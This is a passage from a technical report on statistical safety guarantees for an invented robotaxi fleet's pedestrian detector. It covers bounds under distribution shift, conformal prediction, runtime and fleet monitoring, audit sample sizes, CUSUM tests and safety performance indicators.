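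More clean driving doesn't remove this floor. If an assessor starts with a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 trips, the worst-case prediction is still based on 1 in 1,000 after a billion clean trips. Bishop and colleagues themselves call this result neither useful nor credible. They suggest using simulation and verification alongside driving to justify a lower rate and a higher P over time. How much these methods can improve either value is an open question, and it matters more for a robotaxi operator than any refinement of the formula.

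The basic method also fails after a single mishap, which proves that the system has a fault, so P drops to zero and the horizon disappears. Bishop and colleagues defend this for the early period. If the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong sign that something is wrong. Later, the rule is too harsh, because a system that exactly meets its target has a 10% chance of a mishap by the time it has covered a tenth of the average distance between mishaps, and a 50% chance by seven tenths. Ordinary statistics can be used once there have been enough mishaps, but the method doesn't cover the period between the first mishap and that point.

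For the robotaxi operator, a promise of no mishap makes sense only for events much rarer than injuries or late detections, such as a death caused by the self-driving system. The operator's limit for the whole vehicle is one injury collision per million miles, and a fleet exactly at that limit has only a 5% chance of going three months without one. For injuries and late detections, the operator has to promise a rate instead, with an upper bound calculated from counted events. If it promises no deaths caused by the system, it also has to decide in advance who will judge whether the system caused a given crash, because a single verdict can end the guarantee.

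## Allowing for changing conditions in the guarantee

The robotaxi operator's test supports an upper bound of 5 late detections per 10,000 relevant encounters, and the limit is 10. This margin leaves room for some change in conditions after release, but the operator has to state what kinds of change it assumes and how large they can get.

### Why the operator has to assume something

If the operator assumes nothing about how conditions will change, the only upper bound it can guarantee on the rate of late detections is 100%. The test contained 10 late detections, and if every future encounter resembled one of those 10, the detector would be late every time. More testing doesn't lower this bound, because any detector that is ever late has some weakness that could become common. Correia and Louizos (2025) conclude more generally, in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*,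 that nobody can guarantee the reliability of prediction methods under arbitrary new data.

A guarantee that allows for changing conditions has to assume more than that the correct answers stay the same. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with points at small, equal intervals along a line. The old data come from the odd-numbered points, which all have the label 0, and the new data come from the even-numbered points, which all have the label 1. No point changes its label, and any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of the old and new data. But a model that learned to answer 0 is wrong on practically all the new data.

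The survey also covers theorems from 2010 about models that learn from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. Even if the correct answers stay the same, on some problems every learning method has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time, however much data it has. This remains true if the old and new data look alike to the models under consideration, or if a single model could do well on both, but learning becomes possible when both conditions hold. So an operator can't count on unlabelled images from the new season to repair its detector.

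### Limiting the total change

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the share of encounters at night rises from 20% to 35%, the distance is at least 0.15.

This distance limits how much the error rate can rise. Let p(s) and q(s) be the shares of encounters of type *s* before and after release, where *s* describes the encounter completely, including the correct output. Let ℓ(s) be the loss, which is 1 for a late detection and 0 otherwise. (The argument works for any loss between 0 and 1.) Then:

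new rate − old rate = Σ [q(s) − p(s)] × ℓ(s)

Types that become rarer add nothing or a negative amount, so leaving them out can't lower the sum. For the other types, ℓ(s) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 can't lower the sum either. What remains is the total increase in share among the types that become more common, which equals the total variation distance:

new rate ≤ old rate + total variation distance

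The operator needs 0.0005 plus the distance to be no more than 0.001, so the distance can be at most 0.0005. All the changes together could then replace only 50 of a month's 100,000 encounters with encounters of other types, but longer nights alone replace 15,000.

Nobody could verify a distance that small. Measuring the night share alone to within 0.0005 would take the operator about 2.5 million encounters, or two years of driving, and the distance also depends on every other way of dividing up the encounters. Redko and colleagues note that no finite sample is enough to estimate the distance for arbitrary distributions. Two sets of camera images never share an identical image, so they look completely different when compared directly, even if they come from the same street on the same day.

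Researchers have therefore proposed a distance that counts only the differences a limited family of models can detect. Engineers estimate it by training a model to tell old images from new ones. The resulting bound must include an allowance for sampling error. With 34,000 encounters from each period, that allowance is about 0.33 at 95% confidence even for linear rules with ten parameters, which is over 600 times the operator's margin.

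### Limiting how common each situation becomes

The operator can instead assume that no type of encounter becomes more than *c* times as common as it was in the test. Then q(s) ≤ c × p(s) for every *s*, and:

new rate = Σ q(s) × ℓ(s) ≤ c × Σ p(s) × ℓ(s) = c × old rate

This suits rare errors much better, because the increase is proportional to a rate that is already low. The operator's margin allows a cap of 2. Longer nights need a cap of 1.75, but the start of the school term triples the share of encounters with children, which would exceed the limit of 2.

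An example based on one in the survey shows that the error rate can rise by the full factor the cap allows. In it, three kinds of encounter are equally common in a test, and the detector gets one kind wrong, so its error rate is 1/3. One kind then disappears and the other two make up half of encounters each, so no kind is more than 1.5 times as common as before. If the kind the detector gets wrong remains, the error rate rises to 1/2, which is 1.5 times the old rate. If that kind is the one that disappeared, the error rate falls to zero. The test data don't show which kind will disappear.

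The cap fails for objects that never appeared in the test, such as the first electric scooters. Their old share was zero, and no multiple of zero covers them. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) deals with this by giving the part of the new data that lies outside the range of the old data its own term. If *u* is the share of such encounters, and the detector might be late in all of them, then:

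new rate ≤ c × old rate + u

With a cap of 1.75, the first term is 8.75 per 10,000. That leaves room for 1.25 unfamiliar encounters per 10,000, or about 12 a month.

### Reweighting known conditions

If the operator knows the error rate in each condition, the weighted sum of those rates gives a tighter bound than either assumption above. Suppose further testing shows that the detector's rate is at most 0.001 at night and 0.000375 by day. With 20% of encounters at night, the overall rate is:

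0.20 × 0.001 + 0.80 × 0.000375 = 0.0005

If the night share rises to 35%, it becomes:

0.35 × 0.001 + 0.65 × 0.000375 ≈ 0.00059

Over a window of 300,000 encounters, that is 28 extra late detections. The operator doesn't need to forecast the share of encounters at night, because an average of the day and night rates can't exceed the higher of the two. The night rate of 0.001, which happens to equal the operator's limit, is therefore an upper bound for any mix of day and night.

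The table compares the four bounds for the same change, a rise in the night share from 20% to 35%.

| What the operator assumes | Bound per 10,000 encounters | What would make the assumption false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.15 | 1,505 | Almost any further change in the mix of encounters |
| No situation becomes more than 1.75 times as common | 8.75 | A new object, or a rare situation that doubles |
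| Fixed rates by night and by day, night share of 35% | 5.9 | A different rate within night or day, or a wrong forecast |
| Fixed rates by night and by day, any night share | 10 | A different rate within night or day |

The last two bounds depend on the rate within each condition staying fixed, and "night" may be too broad a category for that. Suppose a tenth of night encounters happen in rain, at a rate of 40 per 10,000, and the rest are dry, at 6.7 per 10,000. The average is 10 per 10,000. If a wet autumn raises the rainy share to 30%, the night rate rises to 16.7 per 10,000, and the worst-condition bound no longer holds. With a night share of 35%, the overall rate is only 8.3 per 10,000, so a promise about the average would still hold. The operator also has to add to each condition's rate any increase with age found in back-testing.

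Using finer categories makes it more believable that the rate within each one stays fixed, but each category needs its own test data. About 6,800 of the 34,000 encounters in the original test were at night. If 4 of the test's 10 late detections were also at night, the 95% upper bound on the night rate is 13.5 per 10,000, above the limit. At the same observed rates, the operator would need about 17,000 night encounters to bring that bound down to 10 per 10,000, and about 45,000 daytime encounters to bring the daytime bound down to 3.75 per 10,000.

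An operator might also train separate detectors for day and night and combine their outputs. Redko and colleagues describe a 2008 result showing that, with fixed weights, the combination can be wrong half the time even if each detector is perfect in its own condition. If the weights instead depend on how likely each input is under each condition, the combined error rate is no higher than the worse detector's.

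### Robust evaluation and conformal prediction

Distributionally robust evaluation generalizes these calculations. Engineers define a set of distributions that the detector might operate under and report the worst error rate in the set. A distance, a cap or a list of conditions can define this set, and the operator can choose a narrower one. If the operator assumes fixed rates and a night share between 15% and 40%, the worst case is a 40% night share, which gives 6.25 late detections per 10,000.

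Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around a model's output. Suppose a planner forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and engineers want a circle around the forecast that contains the true position 90% of the time. They take 999 recorded pedestrians that the model didn't train on, measure the forecast's error for each, and use the 900th smallest error as the radius. If the next pedestrian comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, that pedestrian's error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, regardless of how the model works.

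Conformal prediction requires the recorded and future cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probabilities. Its 90% coverage also holds only on average over the calibration samples that engineers might have drawn. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how coverage varies between samples on nuScenes, a public collection of driving records. They forecast vehicles' positions six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and direction, and drew a circle around each forecast. They calibrated the circle's radius 1,000 times, using 1,000 trajectories each time. The circles contained the true position 90.1% of the time on average, but only 55% of the calibration samples produced a circle that reached 90%. Raising the radius from 24 metres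 to between 26 and 27 brought nearly all of them up to 90%. An operator needs the larger circle because it has only one calibration sample and can't rely on the average.

For a detector, the quantity to control is the share of objects it misses. Conformal risk control does this by choosing the highest confidence setting at which the following holds, where *n* is the number of calibration examples:

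n/(n + 1) × average loss + 1/(n + 1) ≤ permitted loss

With 10 late detections in 34,000 encounters, the left side is 11/34,001, or 3.2 per 10,000. This is below the earlier upper bound of 5 per 10,000 because it limits only the expected rate, without 95% confidence. No setting can meet the target if the detector produces no box for some pedestrians at any level of detection confidence.

### Driving experiments under shift

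Taylor, Picón and Dhakal's *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied this method to an existing detector and allowed it to miss 20% of labelled objects. Long and colleagues calibrated their circles on vehicles driving straight and tested them on turning vehicles. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) tested trajectory forecasts at higher speeds than those used for calibration.

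| Change after calibration | Target | Result without correction | Result with correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear day to night | At most 20% missed | 28–36% missed | Within target, with 43–117 false alarms per image |
| Mixed bad weather to fog | At most 20% missed | 25% missed | About 19% missed, with at most 6.2 false alarms per image |
| Straight driving to turning | 90% inside a circle | 67% inside a 20 m circle | 91–97% inside circles of 30–37 m |
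| Low speed to high speed | 90% covered | 99.8% covered | None needed |

People cannot reliably judge the loss from how different two settings seem. Long and colleagues also compared Boston with Singapore. The error that 90% of forecasts stayed within differed by only 0.2 metres between the two cities, but it was 9.5 metres larger for turning vehicles than for those driving straight.

A vehicle could hardly plan a path around the corrected circles, which have a radius of 30 metres, although a better forecasting model would make them smaller. The correction also depends on an allowance for the shift, here 5 to 8 metres. An operator that had recorded only straight driving would have to guess this allowance.

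Taylor and colleagues calibrated a separate setting for each condition. This requires labelled images from every condition and a vehicle that can recognise which condition it is in. Their camera-based weather estimators couldn't identify fog. A 20% miss budget per image also can't be compared with the operator's limit, which is expressed in encounters.

The high-speed result is good news about that model, but it is weak evidence for the method because the theorem didn't cover the change in speed, which happened to be harmless. The paper argues that conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, not identical distributions, but exchangeable data always have identical distributions, as Correia and Louizos point out.

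Some conformal methods for object detection address errors in the boxes drawn around detected objects, so they can't help when the detector misses a pedestrian. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) puts margins around the corners of these boxes in three driving datasets. Making the margins wider for uncertain boxes and narrower for the rest improved one measure of the boxes' precision by up to 19% without losing coverage.

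A planner's calibration data can also go out of date because road users respond to the vehicle's caution. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrates repeatedly as the behaviour changes, and reports success rates up to 9.6% higher than other conformal methods in simulations with two or three road users. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a generative model to produce data for the new environment and add a conformal margin for that model's errors. They also tested their method in simulation.

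### Weighted and adaptive forms

In conformal prediction, engineers can also weight the calibration examples, much as they would reweight day and night. If they know how much more or less common each kind of input has become, they can use that ratio as the weight and recover the promised coverage, as long as the correct answer for each input stays the same.

If they don't know the ratio, they can choose weights in advance, usually larger ones for recent data. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage is then at most a weighted sum of total variation distances, one for each calibration example. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes if that example and the new one swap places. If the distance is 0.10 for each example in the older half of the data and 0.02 for each in the newer half, equal weights limit the loss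 to 0.06, so a target of 90% becomes a guarantee of 84%. Giving the newer half 90% of the weight lowers the bound to 0.028 and raises the guarantee to about 87%. But the distances are unknown in practice, and even a loss of 0.028 is 28 times the robotaxi operator's limit.

Adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drops all assumptions about the data. It keeps a working error level and changes it after each outcome:

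next level = current level + step × (target − error)

Here "error" is 1 if the true answer fell outside the margin and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers the level and so widens the next margin, while a success narrows it slightly. For any sequence of data, the average error over T predictions differs from the target by at most:

(max(starting level, 1 − starting level) + step) / (T × step)

This guarantee covers the average miss rate over a long period, not safety at each moment. With a target miss rate of 10% and the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use, the method can miss 23 times in a row before its margin becomes infinitely wide. The guarantee depends on allowing infinite margins. An infinite margin only makes a stock price forecast useless, but it stops a vehicle from moving, because the vehicle has to allow for a pedestrian anywhere.

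The method works poorly when the target error rate is very low. With a target of 1 in 1,000 and the same step, a single error makes the margin infinite for the next 799 encounters, or about six hours of the fleet's driving. A step a hundred times smaller avoids this, but the guarantee then allows about 20,000 errors above the target. The method also needs feedback on whether each prediction was wrong, and a vehicle that misses a pedestrian usually gets none.

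Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that tight control of the average can make reliability at each moment worse. Even a perfectly calibrated method with a 10% error rate makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 predictions, give or take about 30 by chance. If engineers insist on a total much closer to 1,000, the method has to widen its margins after bad luck and narrow them after good luck, although nothing on the road has changed. If the permitted deviation in the average over T predictions shrinks no faster than 1/√T, this loss of reliability disappears, up to a constant factor. Later adaptive methods limit errors over short periods, but *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) needs an additional smoothness assumption to turn its result into a bound on short-term coverage.

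### Whether anyone can check the assumptions

Every useful bound under changing conditions depends on an assumption about future data. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) argues that without labelled data from the new conditions, nobody can verify such assumptions or, therefore, predict how well a method will work. This objection is correct on launch day, since an operator that has never driven in the city's winter can't confirm its winter error rates.

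The operator can monitor a stated assumption after launch, but some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. To measure the share of encounters that happen at night, the operator needs only a clock and a count of encounters. One week's 23,000 encounters are enough to measure this share to within about 0.6 percentage points, so the operator would notice almost at once if it exceeded the 40% limit.

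A change in the rate of late detections within a condition takes longer to detect, because reviewers have to find the late detections. If 35% of encounters happen at night, the fleet has 35,000 night encounters a month, so a doubling of the night rate would raise the monthly count of late detections from 35 to 70. Reviewers who check every encounter would see that clearly. If they check only 1 in 20, they would expect to find 3 or 4 late detections instead of about 2, a difference that could easily be chance. Continuous tests on live data can shorten the delay, but some harm may occur before any test detects the change.

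The operator can only partly check a cap on every possible situation, because it can count only the situations on its list and could never confirm a total variation distance of 0.0005.

The operator is therefore better off promising a rate under assumptions about named conditions and reserving part of the margin for conditions it hasn't listed. If the night share is at most 40% and the rates stay fixed, the bound is 6.25 per 10,000, which is 3.75 below the limit. That margin covers about 37 encounters a month in unlisted conditions, even if the detector is late in every one.

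## Monitoring whether the guarantee still holds

Each of the 200 taxis in the invented fleet has about 500 relevant pedestrian encounters a month. At 5 late detections per 10,000 encounters, the upper bound from the operator's test, a taxi has one late detection every four months on average. At the limit of 10 per 10,000, it has one every two months. The guarantee depends on the difference between these rates, which is too small to detect with data from a single taxi.

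Monitoring involves two jobs. A runtime monitor checks the detector's inputs, outputs or uncertainty while the vehicle drives, and has a second or two to slow the vehicle if it detects a problem. Fleet monitoring combines records from all the vehicles over weeks to check whether the error rate is still within the bound.

### Protecting the vehicle in the next few seconds

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) sorts runtime monitors by what they check. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares conditions such as visibility and position with the domain's limits. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector looks for inputs unlike the training data, for example by measuring how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours in the training set. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's internal signals or outputs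 for signs that the model is about to be wrong.

Unfamiliar inputs only partly overlap with the inputs that cause errors. A detector may find a pedestrian in a carnival costume it has never seen, but miss one in ordinary clothes who is half hidden by a parked car. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a model that failed to learn one traffic sign because engineers had tuned it for the highest overall score. If the training images included that sign, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images is unlikely to flag it.

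In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured the size of this problem for missed people. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on everyday photographs and tested how well several monitors could identify the images in which it had missed someone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, three OOD detectors scored between 0.525 and 0.543. Another monitor compares YOLOv8's internal signals with those of a general-purpose image model and was trained on labelled examples of YOLOv8's failures. It scored 0.929.

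Across all the ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people. The trained monitor then rejected the images it judged unsafe, at a setting meant to reject 5% of the good ones, and the detector found 84.5% of the people in the rest. In images with rain, snow or fog, the same setting raised the figure only from 66.1% to 71.4%. OOD detectors did better on very unusual images. On line drawings, one beat the trained monitor by 34.1% to 29.5%.

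The trained monitor had an advantage in this comparison because it could learn from labelled failures, which the OOD detectors did not have. An operator that audits its fleet will have such labels, so the monitor would have the same advantage in practice. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also notes that methods tuned to detect unfamiliar data generally do poorly at detecting failures.

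Monitoring a detector's own confidence scores may not reveal a missed pedestrian, because the scores describe only the boxes the detector has drawn, and a missed pedestrian may have no box. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested this with a lidar detector on the nuScenes driving records. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the vehicle. The detector's confidence separated failures from good frames worse than chance, with a score of 0.436. They suggest that crowded frames contain both more misses and more high-confidence boxes.

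Yatbaz and colleagues' own monitor summarises the detector's internal signals over four successive frames. It scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used one frame at a time. To catch 50% of the failures, it had to flag 24% of the good frames; to catch 80% it had to flag 50%, and to catch 95% it had to flag 76%. The test set had 918 failures in 6,019 frames, so at the last setting about 18% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if frames were flagged at random. That is too unreliable to trigger braking, and Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supplementary signal that needs little computation, rather than a safety mechanism in its own right.

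Late detections in the robotaxi example are much rarer than these failures, which makes false alarms harder to avoid. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of late detections and flags only 1% of other encounters, which is better than either of the monitors above. In a month it catches 45 of the fleet's 50 late detections and raises about 1,000 false alarms, or five per taxi. If the taxi brakes hard at each false alarm, it needlessly risks a rear-end collision. If it only slows by a few miles an hour, the operator may find the false alarms acceptable.

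Engineers can also adjust an uncertainty estimate for current driving conditions. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for an automated parking system. They trace each hazard back to measurable conditions, such as fog, illumination and speed, and combine these with evidence about the model and its data in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. While the car drives, its sensors supply the current conditions and the network returns an expected level of safety and a variance. They also use simulations to learn the limits of safe conditions. An engineer has to review these limits because they can contradict each other. In the published example, one rule excludes all speeds above 44 km/h in dim light, while another permits speeds above 57 km/h in the same light if less than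 about 2 cm of rain falls per hour.

A second sensor can reveal errors that the first one misses. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) fitted a Volkswagen with a function monitor, which checks whether a system's output meets a safety requirement. Here the requirement is that a camera model and a lidar model agree about every object in a safe zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance, so disagreements about distant objects don't raise alarms. In a car park, the team placed a box bearing a poster of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera model labelled it a truck, the lidar model detected only a few points, and the monitor stopped the car when the box entered the zone.

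The car also had an anomaly monitor, which stopped the car for a person lying on the ground because the training data contained no one in that posture. After the team retrained the model on the recording, the model recognised the person and the alarm no longer sounded. Aslam and colleagues call these tests qualitative and give no rates of misses or false alarms. The repeat test used the same scene, so it is weak evidence that the model would recognise other people lying in other roads.

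If two sensors disagree, one of them is wrong, but a third sensor is needed to identify which one by majority vote. The function monitor raises no alarm when both sensors miss the same pedestrian, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

Some monitors forecast the vehicle's safety margin instead of detecting the component's mistakes. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, point out that a car which mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck may still keep a safe distance. Their monitor uses the component's recent outputs and the operating conditions to forecast, for example, how far a taxiing aircraft will stray from the runway's centreline. It raises an alarm if the pessimistic end of the forecast crosses a limit, which is 5 metres in the taxiing example. The method worked in simulations of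 taxiing and lane keeping, and it suits bought-in components because it needs no access to their internals. It is less suited to missed pedestrians, because it can't forecast the distance to someone the vehicle hasn't detected.

### Input drift and loss of performance

Over a period of weeks, the detector's input is the easiest thing to monitor because nobody has to label it. SafeML is a family of methods for comparing operating data with training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that makes this comparison in three steps.

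1. The software calculates the Wasserstein distance between the new data and the training data. This is the smallest average distance by which the values in one sample would have to move to turn it into the other.
2. It resamples the data many times and counts how often the resampled distance is at least as large as the observed one. That share is the p-value, and a low one means that chance is an unlikely explanation.
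3. It repeats this for the red, green and blue channels and declares the input unreliable if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or lower.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues apply this to traffic-sign recognition in a simulated convoy, where a vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control after an alarm. A fleet operator can run the same kind of test on each week's images.

With that much data, the test detects changes that don't matter. Suppose the share of encounters at night rises from 20% to 21%. In a week with 23,000 encounters, that is nearly four standard errors, so the p-value is far below 0.01. But the detector is late in 10 of every 10,000 encounters at night and 3.75 by day, so the change adds only 0.06 late detections per 10,000 encounters. Autumn leaves could also change the colours in every image without making pedestrians harder to detect.

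Performance can also get much worse while the input statistics barely change. The rate doubles from 5 to 10 per 10,000 if just 5 encounters in 10,000 change into a kind that the detector always finds late, and no practical drift test would notice so small a change. A software update that delays the detector's output by a third of a second doesn't change the images at all, and neither does a new traffic law that makes the planner's old response wrong.

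Input statistics are therefore useful for checking the guarantee's assumptions, such as the 40% limit on encounters at night, but someone has to examine the detector's errors to tell whether it still meets the bound.

### How many encounters to audit

In an audit, reviewers watch recordings of randomly chosen encounters and decide whether each detection was late. Suppose the operator can afford 20,000 audits a month, a fifth of all encounters. It wants to notice if the rate rises from 5 to 10 per 10,000, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real rise (the test's power). A standard approximation gives the number of encounters:

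n = (1.645 × √p₀ + 1.282 × √p₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the acceptable rate and p₁ is the rate to detect. The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 1.282 to the 90% power. With p₀ = 0.0005 and p₁ = 0.001, the sample needed is about 24,000 encounters, or 1.2 months of audits. In that sample, a detector would average 12 late detections at the acceptable rate and 24 at the higher rate, so the operator raises an alarm at 18 or more. Because the count has to be a whole number, the exact chance of a false alarm is 6% and the power is 91%.

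| Change to detect | Encounters needed | Time at 20,000 audits a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 15 late detections per 10,000 | 7,500 | 11 days |
| 5 to 10 per 10,000 | 24,000 | 1.2 months |
| 5 to 7.5 per 10,000 | 83,000 | 4.1 months |
| 5 to 10 per 10,000 in encounters with children | 24,000 with children | 5 years |
| 1 to 2 injury collisions per million | 12 million | 50 years |

The last row shows why the operator audits late detections instead of waiting for injuries. The detector's limit is one injury collision per million encounters, and telling that rate from twice that rate takes 12 million encounters. Injuries come to light without an audit, so the operator can count them over all 100,000 encounters a month, but reaching 12 million would still take ten years. Auditing late detections doesn't measure how many of them end in an injury, so the operator has to keep checking the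 estimate of 1 in 1,000 separately.

Reviewing all 2,000 encounters with children each month would cut the time needed from five years to one year, which is still four times the guarantee window.

### Testing continuously

A test with a fixed sample size can be checked only once, at the end, because checking it every week would raise the chance of a false alarm well above 5%. It is also hard to detect a drop in performance halfway through a batch, because the good results from before the drop dilute the bad ones after it.

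Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the data. One of them, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, keeps a running score that starts at zero. In this example, each audited encounter subtracts 0.0005, the difference between the two rates, and each late detection adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of their ratio. The score never goes below zero, so months of good performance can't offset a later decline.

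If the operator raises an alarm when the score reaches 5, a detector whose rate stays at 5 per 10,000 causes a false alarm about once every five years. If the rate doubles, the alarm comes after 22,000 audits on average, or 1.1 months. If it triples, the alarm comes in about two weeks.

During those 1.1 months, the fleet has about 55 more late detections than it would have had at the old rate. At 1 injury per 1,000 late detections, that is roughly a 5% chance of one extra injury. If reviewing the recordings takes another two weeks, the operator learns of the change about a month and a half after it happened, when half of a three-month window has passed.

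### Errors in the audit itself

Reviewers' mistakes matter because late detections are rare. If reviewers find only 80% of them, true rates of 5 and 10 per 10,000 encounters will be measured as 4 and 8, and the operator will need 30,000 audits instead of 24,000. False positives do more damage. If reviewers wrongly mark 1 in 2,000 good encounters as late, they add 5 per 10,000 to the measured rate, which makes a good detector appear to be at its limit. A second reviewer can check every reported late detection with little extra work, since there should be only 10 to 20 a month. To measure how many late detections the reviewers miss, the operator can add known late detections to their queue.

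The list the operator samples from is a less obvious source of error. If the list comes from the detector's log, it leaves out pedestrians the detector never found. If the taxis upload only encounters with hard braking, the list leaves out those in which the taxi drove past without braking. The operator can instead build the list with a slower, larger model that processes each recording afterwards and can use later frames, in which the pedestrian is closer and easier to see.

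Reviewers could use runtime alarms to pick out the most suspicious encounters, but the gain is small. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of 100,000 encounters, including half of the late detections. The best split of 20,000 audits is 5,000 on flagged encounters and 15,000 on the rest, with weights to correct for the unequal sampling. This reduces the number of audits needed by only a fifth. Auditing every flagged encounter brings no gain, because it leaves too few audits for the other 90,000.

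### When the log omits the kind of failure

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied the common problem of logs that record a failure but not its type. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows the vehicle's planned path or intervenes, and that can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a hazard. They use conservative Bayesian inference, so their results are worst cases.

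Not recording the kind of failure has no effect until a failure occurs, but it can make a large difference after a single one. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed. An assessor who knew the kind of failure needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. Without that information, about 10 billion seemed to be enough. In 200 vehicles running continuously, with the monitor in each making ten decisions a second, 10 trillion decisions would take about 160 years and 10 billion would take about two months.

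Less information can produce more confidence if the assessor believes that a reliable monitor might raise occasional false alarms but never miss a hazard. One recorded miss shows that the monitor isn't of this kind, while one unspecified failure doesn't, because it could have been a false alarm. An assessor who can't exclude this possibility loses all confidence in the monitor after a recorded miss, however many successes follow. The figure of 10 trillion applies only if there is evidence that even a good monitor makes each kind of error at some minimum rate.

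The method is therefore conservative only relative to the evidence it is given. If the operator no longer knows how many errors were misses and how many were false alarms, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for every possible split and using the lowest. Their reliability targets are illustrative and far stricter than the robotaxi's limit, so an operator shouldn't expect the same thousandfold gap. But the mechanism applies to any fleet whose records count "perception errors" without separating late detections from phantom pedestrians.

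They also show that a long record without failures is weaker evidence if the outcomes depend on one another. If the assessor has any doubt that the outcomes are independent, further success first raises the worst-case confidence but eventually lowers it, because a long run of easy conditions could explain the record equally well.

If a runtime monitor brakes for a pedestrian and no collision follows, engineers can't tell from the log whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in simulation, and the result depends on how they model the pedestrian's reaction. They also need the sensor data from before the intervention, the software version and the driving conditions. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that the labels from these reconstructions are correct.

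### Leading and lagging indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, and leading indicators count precursors such as near misses. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, argues that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough and that regulators need both kinds of indicator.

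For the robotaxi, a rate of 5 late detections per 10,000 means the detector causes an injury about once in 20 months, so a three-month window has an 86% chance of passing without one. If the rate doubles, the chance is still 74%. A quarter without injuries therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the detector has got worse.

The operator's SPIs might begin like this, with invented values:

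| Indicator | Kind | Expected while the claim holds | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of encounters at night | Check on an assumption | 20% to 40% | Above 40% in any week |
| Late detections in the audit | Leading | 10 a month | CUSUM score of 5 |
| Braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for a pedestrian | Leading | 40 a month | 60 in a month |
| Injury collisions caused by the detector | Lagging | One in 20 months | Any |

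Each added indicator raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per window, the chance of at least one false alarm in a window is 64%. The operator has to either set a stricter threshold for each indicator or decide in advance which alarms call only for a closer look.

Many leading indicators come from research on traffic conflicts, which engineers began to study so they could act before crashes happened. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) lists the most common indicators. Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a crossing zone and the next entering it.

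*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that these measures become ambiguous when engineers apply them to a detector's output. If the detector reports a phantom pedestrian, a short time to collision causes needless braking but endangers no pedestrian. If it misses a real pedestrian, there is no time to collision to calculate until it detects them, and the vehicle then has to brake harder. The required deceleration is therefore a more useful measure. At 30 mph with a half-second delay, a taxi that detects a pedestrian 37 metres away can stop by braking at 3 metres per second squared. At 25 metres it needs 4.9, and at 20 metres 6.8. Recording this value for each late detection separates mild cases from dangerous ones, which a count of late detections can't do.

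The choice of safety metric affects whether the guarantee appears to hold. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) compared metrics on normal motorway driving, crashes and near misses, and found no dominant consensus among them.

### What separating crashes from normal driving leaves open

The European Commission's October 2026 test used SHRP2's 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Commission proposal to add leading indicators to the UN rules on monitoring and reporting.

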